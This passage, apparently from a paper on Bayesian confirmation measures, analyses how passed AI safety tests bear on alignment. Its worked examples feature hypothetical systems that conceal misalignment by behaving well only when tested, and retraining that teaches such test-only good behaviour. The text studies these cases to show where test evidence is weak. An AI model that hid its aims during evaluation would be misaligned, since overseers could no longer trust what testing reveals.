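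D and Z now disagree, for both the sceptic and the optimist, about whether the pass or the failure is stronger evidence. The sceptic's pass is about 19 times as strong as her failure on D, but only a fifth as strong on Z. The optimist's failure is more than nine times as strong as his pass on D, but only half as strong on Z. His failure lowers the probability of alignment from 0.95 to 0.497, while his pass raises it to 0.998. The pass scores higher on Z because it removes nearly all of his small remaining doubt, whereas the failure removes only about half of his confidence. If he has to decide whether to release the system, the failure clearly matters more, and D is the measure that scores it higher.

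S, N, M and the covariance measure still give the two results equal and opposite scores. For the undecided assessor this no longer looks like a mistake, since the scores on D, KO and Z are also nearly equal and opposite. But two results aren't equally strong just because both are inconclusive. Eells and Fitelson point out that their examples also work with reports from a very reliable but fallible assistant. Suppose the assistant reports whether a card is the seven of spades and is right 99% of the time. The report "seven of spades" raises the probability that the card is black from 0.5 to 0.83, and the opposite report lowers it only to 0.49. Neither report is conclusive, but the first is far stronger. On D, the undecided assessor's two results are about equally strong because they were about equally probable beforehand, at 0.495 for a pass and 0.505 for a failure.

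## Rival and stronger hypotheses that predict the same pass

The sceptic, the undecided assessor and the optimist all scored a pass as evidence for alignment, but a pass also bears on other hypotheses. In the running example, it raises the probability of concealment from 0.1 to 0.132, so it confirms both alignment and a hypothesis that contradicts alignment.

This is common with incremental confirmation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an infection of unknown origin that antibiotics fail to cure. The failure makes a bacterial cause less likely, and so gives some support to each of several incompatible viral diagnoses. In the running example, open misalignment corresponds to the bacterial cause. Its probability falls from 0.3 to 0.079, and the difference is divided between the other two hypotheses. If the system is misaligned, it is now more likely to be concealing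 its misalignment than to be openly misaligned.

### Aligned and concealing compared

| | Aligned | Concealing |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Posterior | 0.789 | 0.132 |
| R | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| D | 0.189 | 0.032 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.5 | 1.36 |
| KO | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Z | 0.47 | 0.035 |

On R, the pass supports concealment and alignment equally. The other measures all favour alignment, D by a factor of 6 and Z by a factor of 13.5. The likelihood ratio for "concealing" is low because a system that isn't concealing is probably aligned, and an aligned system would have passed anyway. Overall, systems that aren't concealing pass with probability 0.66/0.9, or 0.733.

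The same pattern holds for any two hypotheses that both entail the pass. Write p for the prior of such a hypothesis and e for the overall probability of a pass, with p less than e and e less than 1. The posterior is p/e, and the probability of a pass if the hypothesis is false is (e − p)/(1 − p). The scores are then:

R = 1/e

D = p × (1/e − 1)

Z = p/(1 − p) × (1/e − 1)

likelihood ratio = (1 − p)/(e − p) = 1 + (1 − e)/(e − p)

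R is the same for both hypotheses because it doesn't contain p. D is proportional to the prior and Z to the prior odds, so both are higher for the hypothesis with the higher prior. The likelihood ratio is also higher for that hypothesis, because e − p gets smaller as p grows, and so is KO, which increases with the likelihood ratio.

Alignment scores higher than concealment on these measures only because the tester started with a higher probability for it. Suppose another tester starts with 0.1 for "aligned" and 0.6 for "concealing", and agrees with the first about everything else. The overall probability of a pass is still 0.76, so the two columns of the table swap. For this tester, the pass is stronger evidence of concealment than of alignment on D, Z and the likelihood ratio.

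The pass doesn't change either tester's odds between the two hypotheses. The first tester thought alignment six times as probable as concealment before the test and still does afterwards (0.789/0.132). The choice of measure can't alter this, because a measure only summarises a change in probabilities that Bayes' theorem has already fixed. According to D, a pass does support alignment more than concealment, but that is no reason to worry less about concealment relative to alignment.

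### Matthew properties

Roberto Festa studied this dependence on the prior in 2012. A measure shows the Matthew effect if, when evidence multiplies the probabilities of two hypotheses by the same factor, the one with the higher prior gets more confirmation. It shows Matthew independence if both get the same amount, and the reverse Matthew effect if the one with the lower prior gets more. Theo Kuipers had taken the name from the Gospel of Matthew, where those who have much receive more. Festa also defined three matching properties for disconfirmation. *A Note on Confirmation and Matthew Properties* (Roche 2014) corrected Festa's account of which measures have which properties. Festa had overlooked that some measures, including L, take their lowest value when evidence refutes a hypothesis, whatever its prior.

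| Measure | Evidence raises both probabilities by the same factor | Evidence lowers both probabilities by the same factor |
|---|---|---|
| R | Prior makes no difference | Prior makes no difference |
| D | Higher prior, more confirmation | Higher prior, more disconfirmation |
| L and KO | Higher prior, more confirmation | Higher prior, more disconfirmation, except after a refutation |
| Z | Higher prior, more confirmation | Prior makes no difference |

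If the 0.3 prior for open misalignment is split into 0.2 for systems that lie and 0.1 for systems that steal data, and each kind passes 20% of the time, a pass disconfirms both hypotheses. D is −0.147 for lying and −0.074 for stealing data, the likelihood ratios are 0.22 and 0.24, and Z is −0.74 for both.

Roche hopes that philosophers can narrow down the measures by deciding which of these properties are compelling. That is hard to decide for alignment and concealment. Steel's argument for R applies directly, because the tester's priors came from earlier information and the pass added nothing that separates the two hypotheses. But most people would resist the idea that each good result supports an elaborate story about deception as much as it supports the plain reading that the system is aligned.

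The same resistance arises in Goodman's puzzle about grue emeralds, whose colour depends on when someone observes them. A concealing system has much the same structure, since its behaviour depends on whether someone is testing it. In both cases, D, L and Z give the ordinary hypothesis more support only because it has the higher prior, and they don't explain why it should. Few people miss that explanation for emeralds, because nobody can think of a way for a stone's colour to depend on when someone observes it. But there is an obvious way for an AI system's behaviour to depend on testing, since the system might recognise that it is taking a test. A low prior for concealment therefore needs its own argument.

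Some measures even favour the less probable hypothesis. Festa and Cevolani suggest thinking of confirmation as a reduction in improbability. If the improbability of a hypothesis is 1 divided by its probability, the reduction is

ND = 1/P(H) − 1/P(H | E)

For the pass, ND is 0.4 for "aligned" (1.67 − 1.27) and 2.4 for "concealing" (10 − 7.6). By this measure, the pass supports concealment six times as strongly as alignment. This result fits Popper's preference for bold, improbable hypotheses, and Festa has argued that the reverse Matthew effect is plausible in at least some cases.

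If two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, it seems natural to give more support to the one whose negation predicts it less well. Here that is alignment, because a system that isn't aligned passes with probability 0.4 and one that isn't concealing passes with probability 0.733. Festa and Cevolani show that ND always gives the opposite ranking, and that no measure can combine this principle with a general preference for improbable hypotheses. They argue that intuitions about such principles are often unreliable, which is fair, but ND also rewards irrelevant additions. Adding to "concealing" the claim that a fair coin landed heads halves its prior and doubles its score, to 4.8. A critic could therefore increase the support for a hidden aim by making up details about it, which seems reason enough not to use ND for safety tests.

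### "Not aligned" is a mixture

The likelihood ratio of 2.5 for alignment depends on the false-pass rate of 0.4, which is an average over two kinds of misaligned system. Openly misaligned systems pass 20% of the time and concealing ones always pass, so no misaligned system in the example passes 40% of the time. Elliott Sober's chapter *The probabilistic turn* describes a similar situation, in which half of all coins have two heads and the other half have two tails. A randomly chosen coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, but no individual coin has that probability.

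Let q be the share of the misaligned probability that belongs to systems certain to pass, and f the chance that any other misaligned system passes. By the theorem of total probability,

P(pass | not aligned) = q + (1 − q) × f

In the example q is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, so the false-pass rate is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4. The tester can learn f by running the test on systems known to be openly misaligned, but q is a judgment about which kinds of misaligned system are likely to exist. A tester who reverses the priors for the two kinds, giving 0.1 to open misalignment and 0.3 to concealment, has a q of 0.75, a false-pass rate of 0.8 and a likelihood ratio of 1.25. The two testers agree about how every kind of system would behave on the test and about the prior for alignment. So the likelihood ratio for alignment is independent of the prior for alignment, as Good wanted, but it depends on the priors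 for the rival hypotheses.

The mixture also puts a ceiling on the likelihood ratio. Since f cannot be less than zero, the false-pass rate cannot be less than q, and an aligned system passes with probability 1 at most. Therefore

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/q

In the running example the ceiling is 4. The table shows what happens as the test gets better at catching openly misaligned systems.

| Chance that an openly misaligned system passes | Posterior of "aligned" | D | R | Likelihood ratio | Z |
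|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.789 | 0.189 | 1.32 | 2.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.822 | 0.222 | 1.37 | 3.08 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.853 | 0.253 | 1.42 | 3.88 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.857 | 0.257 | 1.43 | 4 | 0.64 |

The other measures have ceilings too. A pass can lower only the probability of open misalignment, so D for "aligned" can't exceed the prior of open misalignment, here 0.3. Z can't exceed 1 − q, here 0.75, because the rest of the doubt is about systems that pass anyway. The values in the last row are below these ceilings because some of the probability that open misalignment loses goes to concealment. The ceiling on the likelihood ratio is the easiest to use because it doesn't depend on the prior of alignment.

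A developer who calls a single pass strong evidence therefore implicitly assumes a limit on how probable concealment is. To reach Jeffreys's threshold of 10, the developer must assume that systems certain to pass account for at most a tenth of the probability of misalignment. For Kass and Raftery's threshold of 20, the limit is a twentieth. The three assessors in the previous section agreed on a false-pass rate of 4%, which implies that they put this share at 4% or less.

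Small changes to the assumptions make little difference. The ceiling falls from 4 to 3.8 if aligned systems pass only 95% of the time, and rises to 4.04 if concealing systems fail one test in a hundred. To get well above 4 with one pass, the developer needs a test that concealing systems often fail, or independent reasons to think such systems are rare.

### The part of the claim that the test did not reach

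A similar difficulty arises without any deception, because a test samples only some of the situations the system will meet. Good behaviour overall combines two claims, that the system behaves well in situations of the tested kind and that it behaves well in all others. Suppose the claims are independent, the first has a prior of 0.7 and the second a prior of 0.5, and the system passes the test exactly when the first claim is true.

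A pass raises the probability of good behaviour in tested situations from 0.7 to 1, and the probability of good behaviour everywhere from 0.35 (0.7 × 0.5) to 0.5. The probability of good behaviour in untested situations stays at 0.5.

| | Good where tested | Good everywhere | Good where untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Posterior | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
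| R | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1 |
| Likelihood ratio | ∞ | 1.86 | 1 |
| L (natural logarithm) | ∞ | 0.62 | 0 |
| Z | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |

This is the problem of irrelevant conjunction, with good behaviour in untested situations as the added claim. As in the card example, the pass supports the conjunction less than it supports the tested part on D and L, and equally on R. The conjunction also gets less support on Z. A defender of R has to accept that the pass supports good behaviour everywhere as strongly as it supports good behaviour in the tested situations.

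The lower scores on D, L and Z may not help much. Following Glymour, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo gives an example in *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox* (2013) that joins general relativity to the claim that the water released from the Fukushima nuclear plant has acceptable levels of radioactivity. She thinks the Bayesian replies to Glymour hardly solve the problem, because data on the bending of light still count as confirming the conjunction. Likewise, a developer could truthfully report that a pass confirms good behaviour everywhere, even though all the support comes from the tested situations.

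The two cases differ because relativity has no connection with the water at Fukushima, while one system produces both the tested and the untested behaviour. If the tester thinks good behaviour in tested situations tends to go with good behaviour in untested ones, a pass supports both. For instance, if the priors stay at 0.7 and 0.5 but the prior of good behaviour everywhere rises from 0.35 to 0.45, a pass raises the probability of good behaviour in untested situations from 0.5 to 0.643.

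Evidence can also confirm a universal claim while disconfirming one of its instances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a company that reports higher revenues. The report supports the hypothesis that revenues rose across the whole sector, but it may lower the probability that a particular competitor's revenues rose, since the company may have taken that competitor's customers.

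A safety test could have the same effect. Suppose a tester assigns a probability of 0.35 to good behaviour everywhere, 0.45 to good behaviour only where tested, 0.15 to good behaviour only where untested (perhaps the system is harmless but clumsy with test questions), and 0.05 to neither. A pass rules out the last two possibilities. The probability of good behaviour everywhere then rises from 0.35 to 0.4375, while the probability of good behaviour in untested situations falls from 0.5 to 0.4375.

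All the measures agree on whether evidence counts for or against a hypothesis, so none of them can treat this fall in probability as support. Whether a pass supports good behaviour in untested situations depends on how the tester thinks behaviour carries over from one kind of situation to another. A developer who claims this support has to argue for that connection, because the score for "aligned" doesn't establish it.

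### Objections to scoring alignment as a whole

The likelihood ratio for alignment measures how strongly the pass supports alignment over misalignment, but likelihoodists reject that question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, they hold that we should ask only whether evidence supports one hypothesis over another, and only where completely objective likelihoods settle the matter. A. W. F. Edwards and Richard Royall are prominent defenders of this view, and Sober has made similar arguments. For a likelihoodist, the pass favours "aligned" over "openly misaligned" by 5 to 1 and doesn't favour "aligned" over "concealing". A likelihoodist can't compare "aligned" with "misaligned", because the likelihood of "misaligned" depends on q and so isn't objective.

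On this view, a claim of "strong evidence of alignment" is incomplete unless it names a rival hypothesis. If the rival is open misalignment, the pass has a likelihood ratio below 8, where Royall's "fairly strong" evidence begins, while a pass on the harder test has a ratio of 10. If the rival is concealment, both ratios are 1. R ranks the individual hypotheses in the same way but also scores each one separately, whereas a strict likelihoodist would say that the pass supports "concealing" only over a named rival.

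The objection loses its force if the weights in the mixture are objective. *The probabilistic turn* gives the example of a tuberculosis test. If one knows how common the disease is in Wisconsin and how often the test errs, one can calculate from frequencies alone the probability that a resident with a positive result has tuberculosis. A comparable calculation for alignment would require knowing how often developers produce systems of each kind. In the running example, the weights are the tester's opinions, and a likelihoodist is right that a number calculated from them reflects those opinions as well as the test.

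Mayo objects to all the measures, including the likelihoodist's, because she thinks they measure "fit" between evidence and hypothesis, and that fit is too easy to get. Popper had already said that a good fit counts only if it results from a sincere attempt to refute the hypothesis, though he never managed to define this precisely. Mayo develops his idea into a requirement of severity, under which the test must be one that would probably have exposed a flaw in the hypothesis if there was one. If the method would have given the same favourable result even if the hypothesis were false, she calls the result "bad evidence, no test".

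In the running example, an openly misaligned system would have failed the test 80% of the time, but the test had no chance of exposing concealed misalignment. By this standard, the pass is reasonable evidence that the system isn't openly misaligned, but not that it is aligned. Nor is it reasonable evidence that the system behaves well everywhere, since the test could not have revealed bad behaviour in the situations it left out.

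A Bayesian can reply that the ceiling already accounts for this, since a pass is weaker evidence of alignment when a larger share of misaligned systems would pass anyway. But the two approaches still differ when the undetectable flaw is improbable. If q were 0.001, the ceiling would be 1,000, and a Bayesian could call a pass on a very good test overwhelming evidence of alignment. The severity objection would still stand, because the test would be no more likely to expose concealment than before. Mayo's standard seems too strict if it lets any far-fetched rival block the claim, because someone can always invent a rival that predicts the same result. But it seems right when the only reason to set q low is that nobody has seen a concealing system, since tests that such systems pass could hardly have revealed one.

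Mayo also doubts that anyone can assign a probability to the evidence given the "catch-all", the claim that some theory nobody has thought of is true. "Misaligned" includes a catch-all, because there may be ways of being misaligned beyond the two listed in the running example. Nobody can say how often a system with an unimagined fault would pass.

Bayesians reply to both critics that the tester has to decide whether to release the system. A pass may favour alignment by 5 to 1 over one rival and not at all over another, but those ratios alone don't determine the decision. The tester also needs the probability of each kind of misalignment and an estimate of the harm it would do, so someone has to weight the rivals, however uncertain the weights are.

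Depending on the weights, a pass can even raise the expected harm of releasing a system. Suppose an openly misaligned system would do 1 unit of harm, because people would soon notice and switch it off, while a concealing one would do 10. Before the test, the expected harm of release is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.3 units. After a pass, it is 0.079 × 1 + 0.132 × 10, or about 1.39. The pass confirms alignment on every measure, yet the expected harm of release rises slightly. This happens whenever a concealing system would do more than seven times the harm of an openly misaligned one. The test is still worth running because a failure would stop the release. Releasing the system only if it passes has an expected harm of 1.06 units, compared with 1.3 for releasing it untested.

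A likelihoodist can accept this calculation and still deny that the weights belong in a report of the evidence. The developer could publish the chance that each kind of system passes, and leave the probabilities and harms to whoever decides about release. Those chances would be as useful for the decision as a single likelihood ratio for alignment, and they would show readers which rival hypotheses the pass does not count against.

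## Many passed tests, and passes that were expected

Developers rarely stop at one test. If a system passes five, each pass seems to add to the case for alignment, but the measures disagree about how much the later passes add. This disagreement is easiest to see if we leave out concealing systems at first. Suppose aligned systems always pass, every misaligned system passes each test with probability 0.4, and results on different tests are independent given whether the system is aligned. Each pass then has a likelihood ratio of 2.5.

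### Five independent passes

The table scores each pass separately, starting from the probability that the previous pass left behind.

| Pass | Probability of alignment afterwards | D | R | Likelihood ratio | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.789 | 0.189 | 1.32 | 2.5 | 0.47 |
| Second | 0.904 | 0.114 | 1.14 | 2.5 | 0.54 |
| Third | 0.959 | 0.055 | 1.06 | 2.5 | 0.58 |
| Fourth | 0.983 | 0.024 | 1.03 | 2.5 | 0.59 |
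| Fifth | 0.993 | 0.010 | 1.01 | 2.5 | 0.60 |

Measured by D, the fifth pass provides about a nineteenth as much confirmation as the first. Measured by the likelihood ratio, it provides exactly as much as the first, as modularity requires, and KO also stays constant, at 0.43. Measured by Z, it provides slightly more than the first, because each pass removes a larger share of the remaining doubt than the one before.

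In *Measuring Confirmation*, Christensen (1999) compares evidential support to financial support. When an interest group gives money to a candidate, we can ask how many dollars it gave, what share of the candidate's funds that was, or whether the candidate could have managed without the money. He doubts that "how much support?" has a single clear meaning in either case. For the fifth pass, D seems the right measure for deciding whether another test is worth running, and the likelihood ratio for judging whether the fifth test was as good a test as the first.

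A drawback of D is that the score for passing a test depends on when the developer runs it. Suppose there are only two tests, with likelihood ratios of 2.5 and 10. Passing both raises the probability of alignment from 0.6 to 0.974 in either order. But the pass on the weaker test scores 0.189 on D if it comes first and 0.037 if it comes second.

### Why concealing systems break the independence

In the running example, which includes concealing systems, the false-pass rate for a single test is also 0.4. But the rate for two tests is not 0.4 × 0.4, as we can see by following 100 misaligned systems:

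1. Of the 100, 25 are concealing and 75 are openly misaligned. All 25 concealing systems pass the first test, and so do 15 of the others (20%), making 40.
2. Concealing systems now make up 25 of the remaining 40, or 62.5%, compared with 25% at the start.
3. On the second test, all 25 concealing systems pass again, but only 3 of the 15 openly misaligned ones do. So 28 of the 40 pass, which is 70% instead of 40%.
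4. Altogether, 28 of the 100 misaligned systems pass both tests. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.4 would have predicted 16.

The results are independent if we know that the system is openly misaligned, or that it is concealing its misalignment, but not if we know only that it is misaligned, because the first pass then makes it more likely that the system is one that always passes.

| Tests passed | Share of misaligned systems that pass them all | Combined likelihood ratio | Ratio if wrongly treated as independent | Probability of alignment |
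|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.789 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 3.57 | 6.25 | 0.843 |
| 3 | 0.256 | 3.91 | 15.6 | 0.854 |
| 4 | 0.2512 | 3.98 | 39.1 | 0.857 |
| 5 | 0.2502 | 4.00 | 97.7 | 0.857 |

The combined likelihood ratio approaches 4, which is also the maximum for a single test when some systems conceal. The fifth pass by itself has a likelihood ratio of 1.004, a D of 0.0005 and a Z of 0.003. Each pass now counts for less than the one before on all the measures, so their conflicting results for the fifth pass depended on the assumption of independence.

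Wrongly assuming independence is a worse mistake than choosing an unsuitable measure. It puts the probability of alignment at 0.993 instead of 0.857, so the chance of misalignment appears to be 0.7% when it is 14.3%. It also raises the likelihood ratio from 4, which is barely "substantial" on Jeffreys's scale, to 98, which is just short of "decisive". Choosing a different measure changes only how the rise from 0.6 to 0.857 is described. The false assumption changes the final probability, so every measure then gives the wrong score. D is 0.393 instead of 0.257, and Z is 0.98 instead of 0.64.

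Multiplying the likelihood ratios is still correct when the only rival hypothesis is open misalignment. Each pass favours "aligned" over "openly misaligned" by 5 to 1, so five passes favour it by 3,125 to 1. The probability of open misalignment falls from 0.3 to about 0.0001, so almost all the remaining doubt is about concealed misalignment.

More tests eventually help if concealment is imperfect. If concealing systems failed one test in a hundred at random, the combined likelihood ratio would reach 10 after 92 passes. But this also assumes that their failures are independent. A system that hides its aims perfectly on one kind of test could pass any number of tests of that kind.

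### When varied tests add more

Engineers face a similar question when they put together an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, give an identity for the value of a second piece of evidence. If C is the claim, E₁ the evidence already accepted and E₂ the new evidence, then

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

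The left side is R for the new evidence, calculated by starting from the claim's probability given the old evidence. The right side is large when the new evidence would be surprising given the old evidence alone, but not if the claim is also true. Another success is unsurprising after a series of successful tests, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it.

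In the running example, a system that has passed four tests has a 0.9995 probability of passing a fifth of the same kind, so the right side is barely above 1. Suppose the developer instead uses a new kind of test, which all aligned and openly misaligned systems pass but half of concealing systems fail. As a first test it would be poor, with a likelihood ratio of 1.14 compared with 2.5 for the original. As a fifth test it is much better, with a ratio of 1.99 compared with 1.004, and a pass raises the probability of alignment from 0.857 to 0.922. All five main measures agree on both rankings, which differ because of the evidence already collected.

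Fitelson's *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* defines two pieces of evidence as independent regarding a hypothesis if each gives the hypothesis the same support whether or not the other is already known. Whether two passes are independent in this sense can depend on the measure. In the first table of this section, the five passes are independent on L and KO, but not on D, R or Z. When the concealing systems are included again, the passes are not independent on any of the five measures. Fitelson shows that many measures meet some basic requirements for independent evidence, taken from Charles Sanders Peirce, but that only a very small class also meets further natural constraints.

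It is harder to say what makes tests varied in practice. François Claveau discusses a definition used by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, on which pieces of evidence are varied to the extent that they don't share possible reasons for being unreliable. His example is the OPERA experiment's claim that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. The ICARUS experiment could check this claim only partly independently, because both experiments timed neutrinos from the same beam. Similarly, five safety tests with different questions may share a reason for being unreliable if a system can recognise all five as tests.

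Menon argues in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that using different materials or methods doesn't guarantee stronger support either. Two passes can even be weaker evidence than one. Suppose aligned systems sometimes make mistakes, and pass each of two very different tests 80% of the time, independently. Half of misaligned systems conceal their aims and pass both tests, and the other half fail both. One pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, but two have a ratio of only 0.64/0.5, or 1.28. From a prior of 0.6, the first pass raises the probability of alignment to 0.706 and the second lowers it to 0.658, because misaligned systems that pass the first test always pass the second, while aligned systems do so only 80% of the time. Every measure therefore counts the second pass, given the first, as evidence against alignment, although either pass alone would be evidence for it.

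### Passes that were bound to be reported

A pass is also weaker evidence if people would have heard about one whatever the system was like. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked its statisticians where to add armour to its aircraft. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engines. Abraham Wald saw that the engines still needed the armour, because the figures came only from planes that had survived, and planes hit in the engine had often failed to return.

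Published passes can be a selected sample, like the returning planes. Suppose a developer runs five tests of the original kind and reports only one result, choosing a pass if there is one. An openly misaligned system passes at least one of the five with probability 0.67, and a concealing one is certain to. The false-pass rate for the reported result is therefore 0.75, and the likelihood ratio is 1.33 instead of 2.5. The reported pass raises the probability of alignment from 0.6 only to 0.665. With 20 tests to choose from, the likelihood ratio would be 1.01. If the developer had named one test in advance and promised to publish the result, a pass on it would still have a likelihood ratio of 2.5.

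This is compatible with Steel's view that it doesn't matter when an experimenter planned to stop tossing a coin. Someone who sees every toss can ignore the plan, but someone who sees only the results the developer chose to publish has to take that choice into account.

Training a system until it passes is a different case, because the training may also change the system's aims. Suppose the developer retrains any system that fails the test until it passes. In the running example, 24% of systems fail at first, all of them openly misaligned. If retraining makes half of these aligned and teaches the other half to behave well only when tested, the probability that the final system is aligned is 0.60 + 0.12, or 0.72. Anyone who knew the procedure could have calculated this before the first test. Because the final system was certain to pass, learning that it passed provides no further confirmation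 on any measure.

Retraining produced the rise from 0.6 to 0.72, and the size of the rise depends on what retraining does to systems that fail. If it only taught them to pass, the probability would stay at 0.6. Retraining would have to make about 79% of the failing systems aligned for alignment to be as probable after a final pass as it is after a pass on the first attempt.

### Easy tests and old evidence

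Some passes are expected because the test is easy. Suppose all aligned systems and 99% of misaligned ones pass. If the prior probability of alignment is 0.6, the probability of a pass is 0.996, and a pass raises the probability of alignment to 0.602. D is 0.002, R is 1.004, Z is 0.006 and the likelihood ratio is 1.01. But S, the posterior after a pass minus the posterior after a failure, is 0.60, because a failure would prove misalignment.

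A score of 0.60 looks absurd for such an easy test. The case for S comes from a different situation, in which a pass is probable because the tester already knows about it. Eells explains in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* that the standard definition of confirmation uses a particular person's degrees of belief. Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that this causes trouble once the person is certain of the evidence. After the tester learns of the pass, her probability of alignment is 0.789, and so is her probability of alignment given the pass. The definition therefore implies that the pass is no longer evidence for her, even though it's the main reason she moved from 0.6.

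Christensen shows that allowing some doubt about the evidence doesn't solve this problem. As a person becomes more confident of the evidence, the most support it can have on D and R falls, and so does the highest possible likelihood ratio. If the evidence has a probability of 0.99 and the hypothesis 0.75, the likelihood ratio can't exceed about 1.04.

One response is that something counts as evidence for a person if learning it raised her probability for the hypothesis. Christensen objects with the example of a man who wonders whether deer live in a wood. He finds deer droppings, which make him almost certain, and then a shed antler, which hardly changes his confidence. The two finds now seem to support his belief equally, but only the droppings raised his confidence much. The same difficulty arose above for D, because a test's score depended on whether it came first or second.

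Another response is to ask what the person's probabilities would have been if she hadn't known the evidence, but there may be no single answer. For example, a developer who hadn't seen a system pass might have trained it further or never considered releasing it.

### The dispute over S

Christensen's own proposal starts from the idea that D mixes two things, how closely the evidence is linked to the hypothesis and how far the evidence still is from certainty. S removes the second by dividing D by the probability that the evidence is false:

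S = (P(H | E) − P(H)) / P(not-E) = P(H | E) − P(H | not-E)

He illustrates this with a fair die rolled out of an observer's sight. The evidence is that the number is low (1 to 3), and the hypothesis is that it is odd. At first D is 1/6, the likelihood ratio is 2 and S is 1/3. If the observer then becomes 99% sure that the number is low, D falls to 0.003 and the likelihood ratio to about 1.015, even though her grounds for believing that the number is odd have not weakened. S is still 1/3.

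Ellery Eells and Branden Fitelson replied in 2000 that S breaks the rule that evidence supports a hypothesis more when it leads to a higher posterior. From a prior of 0.6, passing the earlier hard test, which 10% of aligned and 0.5% of misaligned systems pass, raises the probability of alignment to 0.968. Passing the easy test raises it only to 0.602. Yet S is 0.39 for the hard test and 0.60 for the easy one, so it ranks the nearly worthless pass higher. Eells and Fitelson's later objection to evidence symmetry also counts against S.

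Climenhaga (2012), in *A problem for the alternative difference measure of confirmation*, notes that their only defence of the rule in 2000 was that popular Bayesian accounts of ravens and varied evidence rely on it. Since a defender of S could give up those accounts instead, Climenhaga offers a direct argument for the rule. A detective who thinks that a murderer escaped through a forest finds the murder weapon there, in sector 12 of 100. She can radio her chief that the weapon is in the forest or that it is in sector 12. On Climenhaga's figures, both reports raise the probability of the escape route from 0.5 to 0.9986. But S is lower for the more precise report (0.50, against 0.77 for the vaguer one), because learning that the weapon was *not* in sector 12 would barely have changed the probability. The sector number is irrelevant to the escape route, so it should not weaken the evidence.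 D, R, L and Z all give the two reports equal scores.

This seems a good reason not to use S to compare passes. Someone could lower a pass's score just by adding the serial number of the computer that ran the test to the description of the pass. Christensen doesn't claim that S correctly accounts for confirmation. In the deer example, S for the antler falls almost to zero once the man has found the droppings, and after he has found both, neither find has a high score.

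He traces the trouble to a distinction between specific evidence and background beliefs, which can't be recovered from a person's current probabilities. For example, one tester starts with a probability of alignment of 0.6 and is about to run the easy test. Another started at about 0.13, ran a test that all aligned systems but only 10% of misaligned ones pass, and is now 99.6% sure that the system passed. Both now give alignment a probability of 0.6 and a pass a probability of 0.996, and both are certain that a failure would mean misalignment. Because these probabilities match, each measure in this debate gives both testers the same score: 0.002 on D, 1.01 on the likelihood ratio and 0.60 on S.

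The low scores suit the tester with the easy test, for whom a pass would change almost nothing, but not the other tester, whose confidence rests almost entirely on the pass. The ordinary likelihood ratio of 10 describes her evidence well, provided she calculates it from the probabilities she held before the test. A developer who cites a known pass as strong evidence therefore has to say which starting probabilities the score is based on and which earlier results they already include.

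## Claims of strong evidence about real AI systems

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby already use confirmation measures in safety engineering, as part of Assurance 2.0, their method for building and judging assurance cases. An assurance case starts from a top claim, such as that an aircraft's control software is safe, and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence.

### How Assurance 2.0 weighs evidence

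An Assurance 2.0 case uses evidence in two steps. The evidence first supports a claim about what was measured, for example that tests covered a stated share of a program. It then supports a claim about what the measurement means, for example that the program contains no unreachable code. Assessors apply confirmation measures to the second claim. For an AI system, the first claim might be that the system passed a test, and the second that it is aligned.

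In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby consider how much the evidence changed the probability of a claim, as well as the claim's posterior probability. Their software tool lets an assessor mark evidence as accepted once its weight exceeds some threshold. They don't insist on exact numbers, and an assessor may instead reason about how the probabilities compare.

They also want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its negation, so they use Good's measure, the logged likelihood ratio L. They favor it because the assessor has to estimate how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false, which means taking the opposing view seriously.

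An example of Good's, which they retell, shows what can go wrong otherwise. Someone knows that he lives in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. He picks a bird at random, and it is a black raven. A black raven fits the claim that all ravens are black, but picking one is about ten times as probable in the second world, where the claim is false, so the pick counts against the claim. For the same reason, the second of two passes counted against alignment in an earlier example, where aligned systems sometimes made mistakes and concealing ones never did.

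Engineers combine testing with other evidence of safety. The most serious failures in a commercial aircraft must be rarer than about one in a billion hours of flight. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out that, without other information, n hours of testing without a failure give only about an even chance of another n hours without one. Showing the required rate by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Certifiers need far less testing because the design and the engineers' checks already give them good reason to think the software has few or no critical faults. If they are 95% sure of this beforehand, n hours without failure can support a prediction of about 10n more failure-free hours.

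According to the 2022 report, such reasons may be unavailable for systems that use machine learning, because these systems lack the kind of structure and design that would provide them. If so, either the prior for alignment must come from somewhere else, or the tests must provide much more of the evidence than they do for an aircraft.

### Screening first, then the posterior

Bloomfield and Rushby later settled on a procedure that uses both senses of "confirmed". In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), the assessor first uses a measure such as Good's to check that the evidence discriminates. If it does, the assessor takes the posterior as the degree of confidence in the claim and uses it to calculate confidence in the claims above it.

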